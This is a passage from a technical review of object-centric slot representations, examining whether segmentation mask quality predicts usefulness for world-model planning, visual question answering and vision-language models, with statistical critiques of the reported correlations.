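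The task also makes differences hard to detect. A random policy succeeds 48% of the time, because only the cube's final position counts, not the arm's. SlotContrast reaches 72.7%, about 25 points above random, compared with a gap of 83 points on PushT. Each success rate is an average over 150 attempts (three training runs with 50 goals each), and chance alone can easily shift such an average by 3 or 4 points, which could hide a modest effect of slot quality.

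### Why hiding slots helped a weaker encoder

If VideoSAUR's slots are poor, C-JEPA plans surprisingly well with them. Nam and colleagues started from DINO-WM, which represents each image by 196 patch vectors and succeeded in 91.3% of attempts on PushT. When they gave the same predictor VideoSAUR's four slots instead, success fell to 60.7%. Predicting all the future slots jointly raised it to 76.0%, and masking during training raised it to 88.7%.

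"Masking" here means hiding slots from the world model, and is unrelated to the masks that segmentation scores measure. During training, C-JEPA receives the slots of three past frames, but for randomly chosen objects it receives only the slot from the earliest frame. It must predict the hidden slots as well as the next ones, though no slots are hidden during planning.

Nam and colleagues argue that this forces the model to learn how objects affect each other. A world model that always sees the block can predict fairly well by assuming that the block will go on moving as before. If the block is hidden, the model has to work out where it went from the movement of the pusher. They support the argument with a theorem about the best possible prediction of a hidden slot $i$ at time $t$:

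$$\hat{z}_t^{\,i} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, z_t^{\,i} \mid \mathcal{N}_t(i) \,\right]$$

The right-hand side is the average of the hidden slot's possible values given $\mathcal{N}_t(i)$, the smallest set of visible inputs that holds all the information the visible inputs contain about that slot. A model that ignores this set will make larger errors on the hidden slots. The theorem follows from the standard fact that an average minimises squared error. It concerns only the training task, so experiments are needed to test whether the same skill leads to better plans.

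Nam and colleagues claim only that the model finds inputs that are useful for prediction, not that it discovers causes, despite the word "causal" in its name. Resani and Shi (2026) stress the same limit in *Do-JEPA*, noting that hiding an object changes what the model sees but not what happens in the world. Their method runs a simulator twice from the same state with different actions and trains the model to predict the difference between the two runs.

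Nazirjonov and colleagues propose a different explanation, that masking makes up for bad slots. They trained world models on both encoders with zero, one or two hidden slots, and with and without proprioception, a direct measurement of the state of the agent's own body (here, the pusher). The table shows success rates on PushT in per cent.

| Encoder | Proprioception | No slots hidden | One hidden | Two hidden |
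|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | yes | 85.3 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| SlotContrast | no | 84.7 | 72.0 | 34.0 |
| VideoSAUR | yes | 73.3 | 85.3 | 83.3 |
| VideoSAUR | no | 74.7 | 52.0 | 49.3 |

With proprioception, hiding one slot raises VideoSAUR's success rate from 73.3% to 85.3%, which reproduces the gain Nam and colleagues found. SlotContrast reaches 84.7% without proprioception or a hidden slot, which differs from VideoSAUR's 85.3% by one attempt in 150. Nazirjonov and colleagues conclude that good slots make both additions unnecessary.

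Without proprioception, a measurement of the pusher's state, hiding slots lowers success for both encoders. If hiding slots helped the model learn how visible objects interact, the benefit should not disappear when that measurement is removed. Nazirjonov and colleagues therefore suspect that the model takes a shortcut by relying on the measurement instead of learning about interactions from the slots. Proprioception can't be helping VideoSAUR by itself, since it makes no real difference when no slots are hidden.

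Two further results count against the explanation by Nam and colleagues. First, their theorem assumes that each slot corresponds to one coherent object, because otherwise hiding a slot doesn't hide an object. Masking should therefore help most when the slots are clean, but it helps only the encoder whose slots mix objects. Second, when they hid slots at random individual moments, so that a model could often fill the gap from the same object's other frames, success was still 84.7%, compared with 88.7% for hiding whole objects and 76.0% for hiding nothing. Much of the gain may therefore come from making the training task harder in almost any way, although hiding connected blocks of slots and frames reduced success to 55.3%.

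The shortcut isn't established either. Nam and colleagues allow the model to use proprioception to infer hidden slots, and to work out the block's movement from the pusher's position, the model has to learn a real interaction. When the pusher's own slot is hidden, however, the model can copy the answer from proprioception. Hiding only the block in one experiment and only the pusher in another would show which improves the plans. Without proprioception, hiding slots in PushT may also leave the model little to learn from, because only the pusher and the block move.

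The table shows that the ranking of the two encoders depends on how the world model was trained. SlotContrast, which has the better masks, leads by 10 to 20 points in three of the six settings. In two others the encoders are within 3 points of each other, and in the sixth, with two hidden slots and no proprioception, VideoSAUR leads by 15. The choice of pooling layer had a similar effect on reinforcement learning agents. Someone who used only the C-JEPA recipe with both additions could have concluded that slot quality doesn't matter for planning.

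### Planners without slots

DINO-WM's high success rate shows that planning on PushT doesn't require slots. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a model, LeWM, that represents each image by a single vector of 192 numbers. It trains its image encoder together with the world model instead of using a pretrained one. LeWM plans better than DINO-WM on PushT and slightly worse on OGBench-Cube.

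DINO-WM and LeWM are another case in which more accurate readouts don't come with better behaviour. LeWM produces better plans on PushT, even though the block's angle can be read more accurately from DINO-WM's features. A linear readout correlates with the true angle at 0.979 for DINO-WM's features and 0.902 for LeWM's vector. More complex readouts narrow this gap but don't close it.

Planning takes less computation with slots than with patches. The planner runs the world model on 9,000 action sequences for every plan, so a smaller representation saves a lot of time. C-JEPA took 673 seconds to evaluate 50 attempts, compared with 5,763 seconds for DINO-WM. *Slot-MPC* (2026) reports that its planner, also based on slots, uses a representation 99% smaller than DINO-WM's. But a single vector is smaller still, and Maes and colleagues report that LeWM, which uses one, plans up to 48 times faster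 than DINO-WM. Saving computation is therefore a reason to prefer slots to patches, but not to a single vector.

*When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (2025) notes that the gains from object-centric models in reinforcement learning often fail to carry over to data unlike the training data, although robustness to changed scenes should be a better argument for slots. Nazirjonov and colleagues tested this robustness in planning by comparing their SlotContrast world model with DINO-WM and LeWM on changed scenes, without retraining.

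On PushT, Nazirjonov and colleagues changed the colour, size or shape of the objects, changed the background colour, or added a distracting object. When an object had a new colour, the slot model kept the highest success rate, DINO-WM's fell moderately, and LeWM mostly failed. All three did poorly with a new background colour, LeWM worst of all. All three failed when an object had a new shape. They attribute this to the fact that a block of a different shape moves differently when pushed, so a world model trained on the T makes wrong predictions even if it represents the new shape correctly.

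On OGBench-Cube, the slot model and DINO-WM stayed close to their original success rates under every change. LeWM handled most changes to the cube and the arm, but its success rate fell close to the random policy's 48% when the background colour changed or the camera was turned by 5 degrees.

LeWM planned badly under new colours, but in a separate test by Maes and colleagues, changing an object's colour in the middle of a recording did not raise the model's prediction error by a statistically significant amount. Suddenly moving an object to another place caused a clear jump in the error. A world model can apparently keep predicting well after a colour change and still plan badly. One possible reason is that the planner depends on distances between vectors over many steps, so small errors can add up or favour the wrong plan.

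DINO-WM has no slots, but it plans with similar pretrained features and is nearly as robust as the slot model. Nazirjonov and colleagues therefore suggest that robustness comes mainly from the pretrained features, with slots adding at most a smaller advantage on PushT. This is the most natural reading, but the models differ in several ways. LeWM's encoder is trained differently from DINO-WM's and produces one vector instead of a grid, and the slot model uses newer DINO features than DINO-WM. Testing a planner that uses a single vector from a pretrained encoder would separate the effect of pretraining from that of dividing up the image.

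The robustness tests also use only one slot encoder, at one level of quality, so they don't show whether better masks make planning more robust. Testing the checkpoints from the first experiment on the same changed scenes would answer that question, and the world models needed for this already exist.

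## Do better masks help a system answer questions about images?

Among current slot models, mask quality poorly predicts how accurately a system answers questions about images. Two studies that measured both reached this conclusion, one with small networks trained for the task and one with large language models. But each compared only a few slot models, so they could have missed a moderate link. Accuracy at reading object properties was a much better predictor.

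In visual question answering (VQA), a system receives a picture and a question such as "How many small cubes have the same colour as the sphere?" It has to find the sphere, identify its colour, and count the small cubes that match. The task depends on relations between objects, as do the comparison tasks on which slots helped reinforcement learning agents most. Unlike those agents, the system is given the correct answer to every question during training.

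### Fifteen ways to represent an image

*Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering* (Karimi Mamaghan, Papa and colleagues, 2025) compares 15 kinds of image representation. Seven are object-centric: MONet, SPACE, Slot Attention, a version of it with a larger image network, STEVE (a relative of SLATE built for video), DINOSAURv2 (DINOSAUR with the newer DINOv2 as its encoder), and a group of small CNNs, each meant to find one object. Another seven are grids of features, including those of DINOv2, MAE and CLIP. The last is a single vector from a VAE.

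The team kept the representations frozen, except for two based on small CNNs, and trained 684 networks to answer questions from them. Each network works as follows:

1. The image model turns the picture into a set of vectors, such as slots or patches. The VAE's vector is cut into pieces to get a set.
2. T5, a pretrained language network, turns the words of the question into vectors.
3. A transformer with 2, 5 or 15 layers takes both sets, plus one extra vector that collects what the answer requires.
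4. A small network reads the extra vector and gives each possible answer a probability.

Three of the question sets use synthetic images, from CLEVR, Multi-dSprites and CLEVRTex, a version of CLEVR with textured objects and backgrounds. A program generated up to 50 questions per image for these sets, asking how many objects fit a description, whether any do, or how two objects compare. The other two sets, GQA and VQA-v2, use photographs.

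The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of the representations, with 15 transformer layers. The last row is for a network that receives only the question.

| Input | Multi-dSprites, all questions | CLEVRTex, counting | GQA, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 patches | 94.2 | 87.2 | 51.3 |
| DINOSAURv2 slots | 94.4 | 87.1 | 51.1 |
| STEVE slots | 97.9 | 73.7 | 41.6 |
| Slot Attention, larger | 91.6 | 46.8 | 40.8 |
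| Slot Attention | 95.4 | 36.2 | not reported |
| SPACE slots | 90.0 | 35.6 | not reported |
| VAE vector | 76.8 | 33.9 | not reported |
| Question only | 57.2 | not reported | 40.6 |

On the simple shapes of Multi-dSprites, all these slot models do well and the VAE does much worse. Even with eight times as many images, five times as many training steps and a 20-layer transformer, the VAE still scores below Slot Attention with a two-layer transformer. On photographs, STEVE and the larger Slot Attention barely beat the network that is given no image.

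DINOSAURv2 builds its slots from DINOv2's features, so comparing the two shows what grouping adds. With a two-layer transformer, the slots gave better answers than the patches on CLEVRTex, Multi-dSprites and GQA. With five layers or more, the patches nearly caught up. The patches therefore contain the information, but a small network has more trouble extracting it. (On CLEVR, DINOSAURv2 did slightly worse than DINOv2, and its results there were very sensitive to the training settings.)

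### Property readings predict answers better than masks do

Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues also trained readouts to predict object properties, using the loss matching of Dittadi and colleagues. The next table shows the Spearman correlation between readout performance on each property and overall VQA accuracy.

| Property | CLEVR | CLEVRTex | Multi-dSprites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
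| Shape | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Material | 0.80 | 0.95 | not applicable |
| Colour | 0.25 | not applicable | 0.60 |
| Horizontal position | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| Vertical position | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

Most of these correlations are strong, but the properties with the highest correlations aren't always the ones the questions are about. On CLEVRTex, material has the highest correlation although no question mentions it. On CLEVR, many questions are about colour, but its correlation is only 0.25. The readout is therefore probably a better test of a representation's general quality than of whether it holds the particular facts needed. Training a readout takes about a hundredth of the time it takes to train a VQA network.

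The study uses scatter plots and descriptions, rather than correlation coefficients, to show how segmentation scores relate to accuracy. On CLEVR, FG-ARI correlated slightly with accuracy, but SC and mSC did not. All three correlated weakly with accuracy on CLEVRTex, and none did on Multi-dSprites. Lower reconstruction error did not indicate higher accuracy either, and on CLEVRTex, models with higher error tended to answer better.

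Three models account for much of the mismatch between the metrics and how well models answer questions. STEVE has a high reconstruction error and a low FG-ARI but gives some of the best answers. DINOSAURv2 also answers well but scores badly on SC and mSC on every dataset, perhaps because it draws its masks on a coarse 16 by 16 grid of patches, which makes them spill over the edges of objects. SPACE usually reconstructs images best and answers worst.

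STEVE's masks also got worse during training. Its segmentation and reconstruction scores began to decline after roughly 20,000 to 40,000 of the 500,000 steps, yet VQA networks still answered accurately using slots from the end of training. Earlier slots might have led to even better answers, but testing this would require training VQA networks on those slots too. In the planning experiments on PushT, by contrast, the masks and the planning success rate both improved as the encoder trained.

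Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues conclude that segmentation scores are not reliable for choosing a model. That is fair for these models, because choosing by FG-ARI would often have meant passing over STEVE. But the data are too limited to support the broader claim that mask quality is unrelated to answer accuracy. The team withheld its correlation coefficients because most had high p-values, meaning that chance could easily have produced them. With six slot models and three training runs each, there are at most 18 networks per dataset. If the true correlation were 0.4, a sample of 18 independent networks would give a statistically significant result only about four times in ten. The team also kept only the STEVE runs with the best masks and reconstructions, which further narrows the range of mask quality.

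The contrast with property prediction is probably exaggerated too. The property correlations also include patch and single-vector representations, some of which are almost no use for answering questions, and such failures raise a correlation. The comparison with masks covers only slot models, which all answer at least 90% of the Multi-dSprites questions correctly. Computing the property correlations for slot models alone would make the two comparable.

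Masks may matter less here than in property prediction, because a property readout receives one slot at a time, while the VQA transformer receives all of them at once. If half a cube is in slot 2 and half in slot 5, the transformer can learn to combine them, though it may then have to avoid counting the cube twice.

*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) tested DINOSAURv2 on CLEVRTex-style scenes with three to six objects, using combinations of shape, size and material absent from training. On the easiest version, question-answering accuracy with a five-layer transformer was 71.9% with 5 slots, 82.5% with 7 and 85.7% with 11. Five slots are too few to give every object its own slot in the fuller scenes, while 11 leave several spare, which the model may use to split objects. This suggests that merging objects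 hurts accuracy much more than splitting them. But the study reports no segmentation scores, and extra slots also give the model more room to store information, which could itself raise accuracy.

### Slots inside a language model

Singh and colleagues put slot models inside a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, so that they could test them on many sets of questions without training a new network for each. A small network called the connector converts each of an image's seven slots into a vector of the kind the language model uses for words. They first trained the connector alone on 558,000 examples, then trained it together with the language model on 665,000 examples of instructions and answers about images.

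The next table gives accuracies in per cent with Phi2, the smaller of the study's two language models. In SugarCrepe, the system must choose between a true caption and a slightly altered false one. The mIoU column shows the masks' average overlap with the true objects in COCO photographs, a measure similar to mBO.

| Image input | Vectors | mIoU | GQA | VQAv2 | SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
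| Random noise | – | – | 38.2 | 44.7 | 49.4 |
| DINOSAUR | 7 | – | 49.7 | 58.4 | 67.9 |
| StableLSD | 7 | 24.5 | 51.5 | 62.1 | 72.9 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 7 | 34.5 | 52.2 | 61.0 | 70.9 |
| DINOSAURv2 | 7 | 27.3 | 53.2 | 63.8 | 76.0 |
| mFRESA | 7 | 30.6 | 53.9 | 65.6 | 77.3 |
| DINOv2 patches | 196 | – | 57.8 | 71.2 | 82.1 |

The row for random noise gives the language model's score when it guesses from the question alone. On GQA, DINOv2's 196 patches add 19.6 points to that score. DINOSAURv2's seven slots add 15.0, about three quarters as much, with one twenty-eighth as many vectors. The slots do much worse than the patches on NaturalBench, whose questions are chosen so that a system that ignores the image fails. DINOSAURv2 scores 3.4% there, and the DINOv2 patches score 8.4%.

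StableLSD has a diffusion decoder, like SlotDiffusion. The study's own model, mFRESA, extends StableLSD by also reconstructing DINOv2's features and the directions of edges in the image.

### A negative correlation from four models

Singh and colleagues argue that segmentation scores are a poor proxy for usefulness, and their main evidence is FT-DINOSAUR. Of the four models with an mIoU in the table, it has the best masks but the lowest accuracy on VQAv2 and SugarCrepe. Across these four, the Spearman correlation between mIoU and VQAv2 accuracy is −0.2.

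That correlation carries almost no information, because 22 of the 24 ways to order four models give one at least as far from zero. Without FT-DINOSAUR, it would be 1, because the other three models rank in the same order on both scores.

FT-DINOSAUR is the only one of these models whose DINOv2 encoder was trained further. Singh and colleagues suggest that this extra training on COCO, which is small compared with DINOv2's original training data, may have made the features less general. If so, the encoder made FT-DINOSAUR's answers worse, and those answers are weak evidence about the value of its masks.

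The sign of the correlation also changes with the test. The study's accuracies for the same four models give these Spearman correlations with mIoU:

| Test | With Phi2 | With Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| GQA | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| POPE (is a named object in the picture?) | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| NaturalBench | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| SugarCrepe | −0.2 | +0.6 |

With Qwen2-7B, the larger language model, four of the five differences are positive. The change is most striking on SugarCrepe, where FT-DINOSAUR trails DINOSAURv2 by 5.0 points with Phi2 but leads it by 3.1 with Qwen2-7B, although the slots are the same in both cases. Which slot model looks better depends partly on the component that uses the slots, as with the pooling layers of reinforcement learning agents. Some of the changes may be noise, because Singh and colleagues trained each combination only once.

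They also scored eight slot models on 10,000 GQA questions for which they had masks of the relevant objects. They report a weakly positive correlation between mIoU and accuracy, 0.35 with Phi2 and 0.50 with Qwen2-7B, but their published scores for the eight models give −0.26 and −0.29. With eight models, a Spearman correlation has to exceed about 0.74 to be significant, so neither pair of correlations establishes that accuracy rises or falls with mIoU.

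The steps that turn StableLSD into mFRESA allow a more controlled comparison, because each step adds one decoder and leaves the rest of the design unchanged.

| Model | mIoU on GQA images | GQA | VQAv2 | SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLSD | 47.9 | 51.5 | 62.1 | 72.9 |
| With DINOv2 features to reconstruct | 55.8 | 52.2 | 61.4 | 75.9 |
| With edge directions as well (mFRESA) | 56.9 | 53.9 | 65.6 | 77.3 |

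Reconstructing DINOv2's features and then adding edge directions improves both masks and answers, but mostly at different steps. The first step raises mIoU by 7.8 points, while accuracy rises by only 0.8 points on GQA and falls by 0.7 on VQAv2. The second raises mIoU by only 1.2 points, but accuracy by 1.7 on GQA and 4.2 on VQAv2. If better masks were the main cause of better answers, the first step should have raised accuracy more than the second. The new decoders presumably improve answers mostly by changing what the slots store.

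### Right answers from badly divided images

A system can answer a question correctly despite two kinds of failure in its slots. Suppose it correctly answers "red" when asked "What colour is the umbrella?" The slot that describes the umbrella may have a mask that also covers half the street. That slot captures what the object is but not where it is, which Singh and colleagues call localization fragmentation. They use the term representation fragmentation when the umbrella's handle and canopy are in different slots, or when the answer seems to come from a slot that belongs to something else.

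An existing score, grounded accuracy (G-Acc), multiplies each right answer by the overlap between the predicted mask and the objects that the question is about. It catches the mask that covers the street but not the divided umbrella, since the pieces together still cover it. Singh and colleagues therefore propose attribution-aware grounded accuracy (AwGA):

$$\mathrm{AwGA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)\;\mathrm{mIoU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(A_i),\, G_i\big)$$

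Here $N$ is the number of questions, and $\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)$ is 1 if the answer to question $i$ is right and 0 otherwise. $G_i$ is the true mask of the objects the question is about, and $A_i$ is the set of slot masks. To find which slots an answer depends on, the method calculates how strongly a small change in each slot would affect the output. TopK joins the masks of the $K$ slots with the largest effect, where $K$ is the number of objects in $G_i$.

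For example, let the umbrella cover 100 pixels, so that $K = 1$, and let its canopy be in a slot of 60 pixels and its handle in one of 40. The two masks together match the umbrella exactly, so G-Acc is 1. If the canopy's slot has the most influence on the answer "red", AwGA compares only that mask with the umbrella and gives 60/100 = 0.6. Other cases work out as follows:

| Case | Accuracy | G-Acc | AwGA |
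|---|---|---|---|
| One slot matches the umbrella and has the most influence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| That slot's mask also takes in 100 pixels of street | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The umbrella is divided 60 to 40 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| One slot matches the umbrella, but the sky's slot has the most influence | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One slot matches the umbrella, but the answer is wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AwGA is useful to someone who needs answers that can be traced to the right part of the picture. But it can't show that masks matter for answering, because mask quality is part of the score. If two systems give identical answers, the one with better masks will usually get the higher AwGA.

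In practice, AwGA depends mostly on the masks. With Phi2 as the language model, its Spearman correlation across the eight models is 0.88 with mIoU and only 0.17 with accuracy. With Qwen2-7B, the correlations are 0.92 and about 0. FT-DINOSAUR ranks seventh in accuracy with Phi2 but second in AwGA. Singh and colleagues point out that AwGA ranks the models almost identically with either language model (a correlation of 0.92). Part of that agreement is automatic, because the masks are the same in both cases.

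Absolute AwGA values are surprisingly low. With Phi2, mFRESA answers 67.6% of the questions correctly but has an AwGA of only 13.9%. Dividing AwGA by accuracy shows that on correctly answered questions, the most influential slots overlap with the relevant objects by 0.21 on average. The language model may often get its answer from slots that mostly cover something else. Many right answers may also hardly depend on the picture, since random noise is enough for 38.2% on the full GQA test. Or the influence measure may pick the wrong slots. When Singh and colleagues replaced it with another common method, AwGA fell by about a third, and the two methods' rankings of six models agreed only moderately well (0.77).

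G-Acc is a better test of whether masks matter, because it lets us compare right and wrong answers from the same model. For mFRESA with Phi2, dividing the G-Acc of 39.2% by the accuracy of 67.6% gives an average overlap of 0.58 on correctly answered questions. The average over all questions is 0.57, so the average on wrongly answered questions is about 0.55, assuming G-Acc and the overall average were computed on the same questions. The system was therefore slightly more likely to be right when the relevant objects had good masks.

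By the same calculation, overlap is 2 or 3 points higher on correctly answered questions for five of the other models, and 17 points higher for SPOT. For FT-DINOSAUR, it is 9 points higher on the questions the model got wrong. Even the usual small difference may not be due to better masks, because a large object in plain view is easier both to segment and to answer questions about. Comparing only questions about objects of similar size would remove much of that effect, and the masks that Singh and colleagues made for their 10,000 questions are enough to make that comparison.

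## Why do the studies disagree, and is good segmentation a cause or a symptom?

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. The studies that found no link, or a negative one, compared a few slot models, some with nearly identical masks, and such a comparison can miss even a strong link. The studies that found a strong link compared models that differ in much more than their masks, so good segmentation may be a symptom of successful training and not the reason the slots are useful.

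| Study | What varied | Range of mask scores | Models | Task | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dittadi and colleagues | Architecture and random seed | Large differences between models | 40 per dataset | Property readings | Strongly positive |
| Nazirjonov and colleagues | Training time of one encoder | Poor to good | Not stated | Planning (PushT) | Strongly positive |
| Rubinstein and colleagues | Source of the masks | FG-ARI 0.71 and 0.87 | 2 | Classification | Mostly positive |
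| Yoon and colleagues | Slot model | FG-ARI 0.91 to 0.94 | 4 | Reinforcement learning | Negative, mostly weak |
| Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues | Slot model and random seed | Best STEVE runs only | At most 18 per dataset | Questions | Weak or none |
| Singh and colleagues | Slot model | mIoU 24.5% to 34.5% | 4 | Questions | Sign depends on the test |

### Similar scores can hide a strong link

A correlation shrinks when the models have similar scores. Suppose that usefulness rises in a straight line with FG-ARI, plus random scatter that is equally large everywhere. If the correlation over a wide range of models is $r$, the correlation within a narrower range is

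$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

Here $u$ is the standard deviation of FG-ARI in the narrow group divided by that in the wide group. The correlation falls because the scatter stays the same while the differences due to FG-ARI get smaller. With $r = 0.9$ and $u = 0.1$, it falls to about 0.20.

The models of Yoon and colleagues scored between 0.91 and 0.94. If a broader collection of models had scores spread evenly from 0.65 to 0.95, $u$ would be about 0.1, and a correlation of 0.9 across that collection would shrink to 0.20 among these models. On any single task, the four models' scores span only about 0.018, which lowers the expected correlation to 0.12. Conversely, a correlation of 0.2 among good models becomes 0.9 if including failed models widens the range tenfold. Correlations of 0.2 in one study and 0.9 in another can therefore come from the same relationship.

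The narrow range of FG-ARI doesn't fully explain the disagreement. On Object Interaction, SLATE and the larger Slot Attention had the same FG-ARI, but their agents' success rates were 0.787 and 0.047. If success rose from 0 to 1 over the broad range assumed above, and its correlation with FG-ARI were 0.9, the differences in success rate between models with equal FG-ARI would have a standard deviation of about 0.2. The actual gap of 0.74 is almost four times that, so something other than the masks must have mattered, and the pooling layer is the most likely candidate.

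The formula also assumes a linear relationship, but planning success on PushT levelled off once the slots separated the objects well. On a plateau like this, better masks no longer help, and the slope is close to zero. If the relationship is linear but the models cover only a narrow range of segmentation quality, better masks still help as much as before and the slope is unchanged, but the effect is harder to detect. Studies with enough models should therefore report the slope and its uncertainty along with the correlation, so that readers can distinguish the two cases.

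### Four models are too few

A rank correlation across four models cannot reach the usual 5% significance level. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, all equally likely if mask quality and usefulness are unrelated. One order gives a correlation of 1 and one gives −1, so even a perfect correlation has a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or about 0.083. With five models, only a perfect correlation reaches the 5% level (2/120, or about 0.017).

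The Pearson correlation across four models is no more informative. If the two scores are unrelated and normally distributed, the sample correlation is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. If the true correlation is 0.2, the sample correlation is still negative about 37% of the time.

Yoon and colleagues found a negative correlation on all four tasks, but these four results provide little more evidence than one would. The same four models appear each time, and their order by FG-ARI is the same on every task apart from one tie.

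A single unusual model can also determine whether the correlation is positive or negative. If four models rank in the same order on mask quality and usefulness, moving the most useful one from the best masks to the worst changes the rank correlation from 1 to −0.2. FT-DINOSAUR has this effect in the study by Singh and colleagues.

Detecting a true correlation of 0.4 in four out of five attempts takes about 47 independent models, and a correlation of 0.2 takes about 190. Hardly anyone will train 190 different slot models, so deliberately widening the range of mask quality is more practical.

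### Forty networks from four architectures

Dittadi and colleagues had 40 slot networks per dataset, but these came from only four architectures. A strong correlation across all 40 doesn't mean that, within one architecture, a network with better masks has more useful slots. The following invented numbers show an extreme case with three seeds per architecture:

| Architecture | FG-ARI of the three seeds | Readout accuracy of the same seeds (%) |
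|---|---|---|
| A | 0.59, 0.60, 0.61 | 62, 60, 58 |
| B | 0.69, 0.70, 0.71 | 72, 70, 68 |
| C | 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 | 82, 80, 78 |
| D | 0.89, 0.90, 0.91 | 92, 90, 88 |

Within every architecture, the seed with the best masks has the worst readout, so the correlation is −1. Across all 12 networks, the Pearson correlation is 0.98 and the Spearman correlation 0.89. With ten seeds per architecture arranged in the same way, the Spearman correlation would still be 0.88. In this example, someone choosing between architectures should pick the one with the higher FG-ARI, but someone choosing between seeds of architecture D should pick the one with the lower FG-ARI.

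Dittadi and colleagues pool the architectures in their published correlations, for every readout and for both ways of matching slots with objects. The correlations therefore don't show whether the link also holds between seeds of the same architecture. The correlation is strong on four different datasets, which makes a coincidence less likely, especially if the architectures rank differently from one dataset to the next.

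Pooling probably also partly explains why SC and mSC are poor predictors. In an appendix, Dittadi and colleagues report that Slot Attention tends to spread the background over many slots, which leaves it with a high FG-ARI but much lower SC and mSC on CLEVR, Multi-dSprites and Tetrominoes. One architecture with useful slots but a low mSC can weaken the correlation across the pooled models.

A simple remedy is to subtract each architecture's average from both scores and correlate what remains. This needs no new training if the individual scores are still available. Otherwise, it requires repeating the main study, which took about 1.44 years of computing time on a single graphics processor. Even with the scores, a correlation within one architecture would rest on only ten seeds. It would need a Spearman coefficient of about 0.65 to be significant, and the seeds' masks may be too similar to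 produce one that high.

### Masks and labels share one list of objects

In a synthetic dataset, the true masks and the property labels come from the same list of objects. FG-ARI is higher when a model divides the image into the objects on this list, and the readout has to predict the properties of those same objects. A model that divides the image in another sensible way therefore scores badly on both.

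Dittadi and colleagues mention that one could instead treat faces and edges as the objects and build shapes out of them. Suppose a model divides each of six equally large cubes into three equal visible faces. Its FG-ARI is about 0.45, although it has found every face perfectly. A readout that uses only one face will also predict the size and position of the whole cube less accurately. But this model might be the better choice for a robot that has to press on a particular face.

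Dittadi's thesis raises a similar problem about objects that occur together. If every training image contains either two red spheres or none, it isn't obvious that a model should put the spheres in separate slots. A single slot can describe the pair, but the dataset lists them as two objects, so using one slot would lower both the mask score and the property score.

This circularity makes property prediction a weak test of whether objects are the right units, but it can't explain all the results. The questions about CLEVR images come from the same kind of list, yet the link between segmentation quality and usefulness was weak there. The link was strong in PushT, although the T-shaped block is one object for a physical reason, since it moves as a single piece when pushed.

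### Three ways a link can arise

- **Masks cause usefulness.** If a slot receives features from one object only, its vector is easier to use.
- **Successful training causes both.** A network that has learned well draws good masks and also stores useful information, and neither leads to the other.
- **The readout decides.** How useful the slots are depends mainly on the network that uses them, so the link appears with some networks and not with others.

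Slot Attention's scored masks can't affect the content of its slots, because they are computed last. The earlier division of image features between slots, described by the shares $A_{n,k}$, could affect that content. In MONet and in methods that start from supplied masks, the mask can affect the vector directly.

Dittadi warns that a failed training run can harm both the masks and the usefulness of the representations. A few such runs would produce a correlation between the two even if mask quality itself had no effect on usefulness.

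The planning result has the same problem, since masks and plans both improved as the encoder trained. Suppose the number of training steps correlated at 0.97 with both FG-ARI and planning success. After accounting for the steps, the correlation of 0.96 between the two would drop to

$$\frac{0.96 - 0.97^2}{1 - 0.97^2} \approx 0.32$$

If the steps had a correlation of only 0.90 with both, the result would be 0.79. Nazirjonov and colleagues could do this calculation with their existing checkpoints.

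The role of the readout is clearest in a robotics study that Dittadi also describes in the thesis. The study used VAEs instead of slot models and trained 11,520 policies to reach or push a cube. The accuracy of simple readouts on unfamiliar scenes predicted how well the policies did on such scenes, but the correlation was significant only when the readout was an MLP, like the networks inside the agent. In one test, readout accuracy was the best predictor for properties that the agent could learn only from the image. Dittadi suggests that these correlations depend mainly on how similar the readout's task and network are to the agent's.

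The same idea fits the slot studies. The positive links come from property readouts, the planner's cost and OCCAM, which all use slots or regions one at a time. The weak and negative links mostly come from systems in which a transformer combines all the slots. This explanation is tentative because the two groups of studies also differ in the range of mask quality and the number of models.

### Good masks with bad slots, and the reverse

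A model can have perfect masks even if its slots omit colour. If each slot stores only an object's shape, size and position, the decoder can still draw the object's outline correctly, giving an FG-ARI of 1. But a readout could only guess the object's colour from the slot, so with eight equally common colours it would be right 12.5% of the time. A model trained to reconstruct each pixel's distance from the camera, instead of its colour, could learn slots like these.

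A model can also have useful slots and still score poorly on segmentation. In a model where each slot stores every property of one object, replacing the masks with vertical stripes that cut equally through all the objects would lower FG-ARI to about 0 without changing the slots or any readout that uses loss matching.

In a third case, the information is complete but mixed across slots. Suppose the cube is at position 2 and the ball at position 6. One slot stores the sum, 8, and the other stores the difference, −4. A readout given only the first slot can't distinguish positions 2 and 6 from 3 and 5. A transformer can recover the positions by combining both slots, since $(8 - 4)/2 = 2$ and $(8 + 4)/2 = 6$.

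These cases show that good masks are neither necessary nor sufficient for useful slots, but they don't show how often trained models behave this way. Some trained models come close. The networks of Dittadi and colleagues often produced accurate masks but wrong readings of recoloured objects, and STEVE supported accurate answers despite a low FG-ARI. STEVE may do this because its transformer decoder receives all the slots at once, so it can reconstruct the image correctly even if the masks are poor.

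### Defining separation without masks

To find out whether masks reflect well-separated slots, one needs a definition of separation that doesn't mention masks. Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, provide one, which they call slot identifiability. They assume that an unknown function $f$ draws each image from true slots $z_1, \dots, z_K$, each of which lists one object's properties. A model identifies the slots if, for every object $k$, exactly one of its own slots $\hat{z}_j$ satisfies

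$$\hat{z}_j = h_k(z_k)$$

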